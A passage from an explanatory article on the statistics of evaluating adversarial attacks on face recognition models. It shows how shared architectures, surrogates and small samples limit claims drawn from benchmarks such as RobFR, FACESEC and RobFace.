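Both calculations assume that the models were drawn independently and at random from some population, but they weren't. It is also unclear which population they would represent, since four of the seven are defended. The three ordinary models alone have a mean of 85.6% and a margin of 40 points, which gives an impossible upper limit of 125%. The t-interval works poorly for three models with rates near the maximum.

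The attacks on all seven models also used the same surrogate, MobileFace. If MobileFace happens to be a good surrogate, all seven rates go up together, and this can't be seen in the spread between them. For the six attacked models that appear in both LFW columns, the average rate is 67.0% when the attack images are prepared on MobileFace and 47.6% when they are prepared on FaceNet. That drop of 19 points is larger than the margin calculated from the spread between models.

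DPA's success rate was lower on CelebA-HQ than on LFW for every model in the table, by 9.8 points on average. The thresholds may explain part of the drop, because Zhou and colleagues set them on LFW for a false-accept rate of 0.1%, and the false-accept rate on CelebA-HQ could be different. But no single correction would convert one dataset's results into the other's. On IR152, with MobileFace as the surrogate, all eight older attacks in the comparison did better on CelebA-HQ than on LFW, while DPA did worse.

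### Six models that look like one

Shared training can make a set of models look more representative than it is. In another test on LFW, again with FaceNet as the surrogate, Zhou and colleagues attacked six models trained with different methods. DPA's success rates were 88.5%, 77.1%, 89.3%, 80.8%, 85.8% and 85.5%. The mean is 84.5%, with a t-interval from 79.6% to 89.4%, which looks like good evidence that the attack works at about this rate on most models.

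The middle column of the table shows that this is false. With the same surrogate, dataset and settings, DPA reached at most 65.0% on the seven other models and averaged 48.9%. BSR, an older attack, also did better on the six models (57% to 70%) than on the seven (16% to 42%). The gap therefore comes mainly from the models, not from something specific to DPA.

All six models that DPA was tested against come from one software collection. In *FaceX-Zoo*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the collection's models on a single set of photographs, MS-Celeb-1M-v1c. To compare loss functions (the formulas that training minimises), they also kept the same lightweight architecture, MobileFaceNet, and the same training schedule. Five of the six methods were in that comparison, so those five models probably differ only in the loss function. The sixth, MagFace, was added to the collection later.

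Features that all six models share do not add to the spread between them, so an interval calculated from that spread cannot account for their effect. The evidence does not show which shared feature matters. Architecture is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the MobileFace model in the table probably has a similar architecture and its rate was only 56.9%.

### What broader evaluations add

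Few later studies match the breadth of RobFR, the 2020 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, although its models and attacks are now dated. It includes 15 ordinary models, which cover several architectures and loss functions, and nine defended models. Three of the defended models alter the incoming image, for instance by compressing it, and the other six were trained using attacked images. The researchers used each ordinary model in turn as the surrogate against the other 14, which gives 210 combinations.

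Yang and colleagues found that altered images transferred best between models with similar architectures or similar loss functions. This is direct evidence that results from related models are not independent. Architecture affected robustness more than the loss function did, and lightweight models were easier to fool. The general conclusions were similar on four image datasets, which supports extending the broad patterns to other datasets, although the exact rates may change.

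A model's robustness can depend on how an attack is allowed to change the image. PGD-AT, one of the defended models, was trained on attacked images in which no pixel could change by more than a fixed amount. Under that limit, in one dodging test, the typical smallest change that fooled it was 5.8 times that of the best ordinary model. When the limit applied to the total change across the image, the ratio was 2.6. Training on attacked images also reduced accuracy on unaltered pairs to between 85% and 91%.

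RobFR left out attacks that resemble glasses, stickers or masks. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covered these with five recognition systems, which are also now historical. Its verification test used one photograph of each of 100 people from LFW, and a second photograph of each person for comparison. The attackers knew nothing about the model they attacked or its training data.

| Dodging attack | VGGFace | FaceNet |
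|---|---|---|
| Small changes across the whole image | 26% | 55% |
| Stickers | 56% | 13% |
| Glasses frame | 79% | 54% |
| Face mask | 67% | 62% |

Stickers worked much better than whole-image changes on VGGFace and much worse on FaceNet, so generalising from either system to the other would have led to the wrong conclusion. The effect of a defence also varied between systems. When Tong and colleagues retrained all five systems with the patch defence DOA, the mask attack's success rate fell from 100% to 24% on FaceNet but stayed above 70% on the other four.

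*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) introduces RobFace, a fixed set of altered images meant to make broad testing fast enough to repeat for every new software version. A developer runs the images through a system once. For glasses, Zhang and Sun generated about 600,000 altered versions from 6,000 pairs and kept 2,334, chosen so that the resulting scores matched those of a much slower attack on a few known systems. They report that the suite is over 200 times faster than existing methods and also works on systems that weren't used in the selection.

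On nine systems, RobFace's scores had correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 with those from the slower attack, depending on the type of change. With so few systems, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 would run from about 0.59 to 0.98, if the systems were independent. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores agree. If the slower attack gave three systems robustness scores of 40%, 50% and 60% and RobFace gave them 70%, 80% and 90% (invented figures), the correlation would be perfect, but every RobFace score would be 30 points too high.

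Datasets also need to be counted with care. Zhang and Sun use five, but two of them, CPLFW and CALFW, are versions of LFW with larger differences in pose and age. Agreement across all three is therefore weak evidence that the results hold for other people.

RobFR, FACESEC and RobFace all use image files from public collections. The glasses and masks are digital drawings on existing photographs, so none of these evaluations shows whether the attacks work when a person wears a printed object in front of a new camera. RobFR also tests only two commercial services, which is too few to represent deployed products.

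### Subgroups

A study may have a reasonable margin of error for its overall rate but still not support claims about particular groups. Suppose 200 independent pairs are divided evenly into eight groups, such as two sexes within each of four race labels. Each group has 25 pairs, so the margin of error for a rate of 50% is 19.6 points. For the difference between two groups, the margin is 28 points, and the true difference must be about 40 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

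Comparing the most and least vulnerable groups is even less reliable. Even if the true rate were 50% in all eight groups, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 28 points on average, so a finding that one group is the most vulnerable could easily be due to chance. A group with no successful attacks isn't necessarily safe either, because the upper limit on its true success rate, by the rule of three, is 12% for 25 pairs.

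A margin of 5 points in every group would require 385 pairs per group, or 3,080 in total. Researchers who cannot collect that many can choose one comparison in advance, such as women against men, and use 100 pairs for each group. The margin on the difference would still be about 14 points.

### Five kinds of claim

One verified success is enough to show that a weakness exists, because the claim is only that such a case can occur. Verification means checking that the system answered correctly before the attack, that the photographs have the right names, and that the altered image stays within the stated limits. Someone also has to confirm that the altered face still shows the original person, and run the test again.

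A few hundred face pairs can support a claim about the attack's success rate in a defined population well if the study draws them at random from that population, uses enough different people, and states the model, threshold and image preparation. For example, a random sample of LFW pairs could show that the attack succeeds on about 40% of LFW pairs with the tested model, but not that it would succeed on about 40% of the public.

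A paired comparison under equal conditions can establish that one method ranks above another for one model, but a general ranking also has to hold when the model and surrogate change. DPA had the highest rate in all 56 combinations of surrogate, dataset and attacked model that Zhou and colleagues reported. Its lead over the best older attack ranged from 0.1 to 72.4 points, so its first place generalises much better than the size of its lead. The order of the other attacks was less stable. In attacks on IR152 with LFW images, BSR ranked third of nine when the surrogate was FaceNet and last when it was IRSE50.

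**For generalising to other systems, the sample size is the number of independent systems tested.** DPA succeeded on more than 40% of pairs for each of the seven models in the first column of rates. Even if those models were independent draws, the share of models on which DPA would do worse could still be as high as 35%, because at that share a sample of seven would include none of them 5% of the time. Shared architectures and a shared surrogate make the real uncertainty larger.

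A claim that a system is robust covers every attack an opponent might use, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If one attack fails on every pair, that result puts a limit only on that attack's own success rate. On FaceNet, FIM had a success rate of 7.5%, while DPA reached 90.8% under the same limit on pixel changes. Testing FIM alone on more pairs would only have measured FIM's success rate more precisely.

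Testing several attacks helps, especially if the testers know the defence and design an attack against it. But attackers choose the method that works best, so past attacks are not a random sample of future ones. Mathematical verification can in principle prove that no change within a stated limit would make an attack on a given image succeed. Zhang and Sun note that such methods often return "unknown" or cannot handle networks as large as recent recognition models. For most systems, testers can therefore claim only that the system withstood the listed attacks under the listed conditions.

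### When a small study is the right choice

Small studies are practical to run early, and they can find large effects. FACESEC's verification test used only 100 people, but the two systems' results for stickers were 56% and 13%, a gap of 43 points with a margin of error of about 12. Thousands of extra photographs would not have changed the conclusion that the two systems react differently. A first study of physical attacks may only be able to test a handful of people, because each one needs an appointment and a fitted object. A few repeatable successes are enough reason to warn the vendor and plan a larger test.

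When models differ widely, testing fewer pairs on more models may be the better design. For the seven models attacked through MobileFace, reducing the sample from 1,000 independent pairs to 100 would widen the margin of error on the average success rate from about 18 points to at most 20. Testing the same 100 pairs on 20 independent models with a similar spread would narrow the margin to about 13 points. However, it would be difficult to find 20 models that do not share their training data, architecture or developer.
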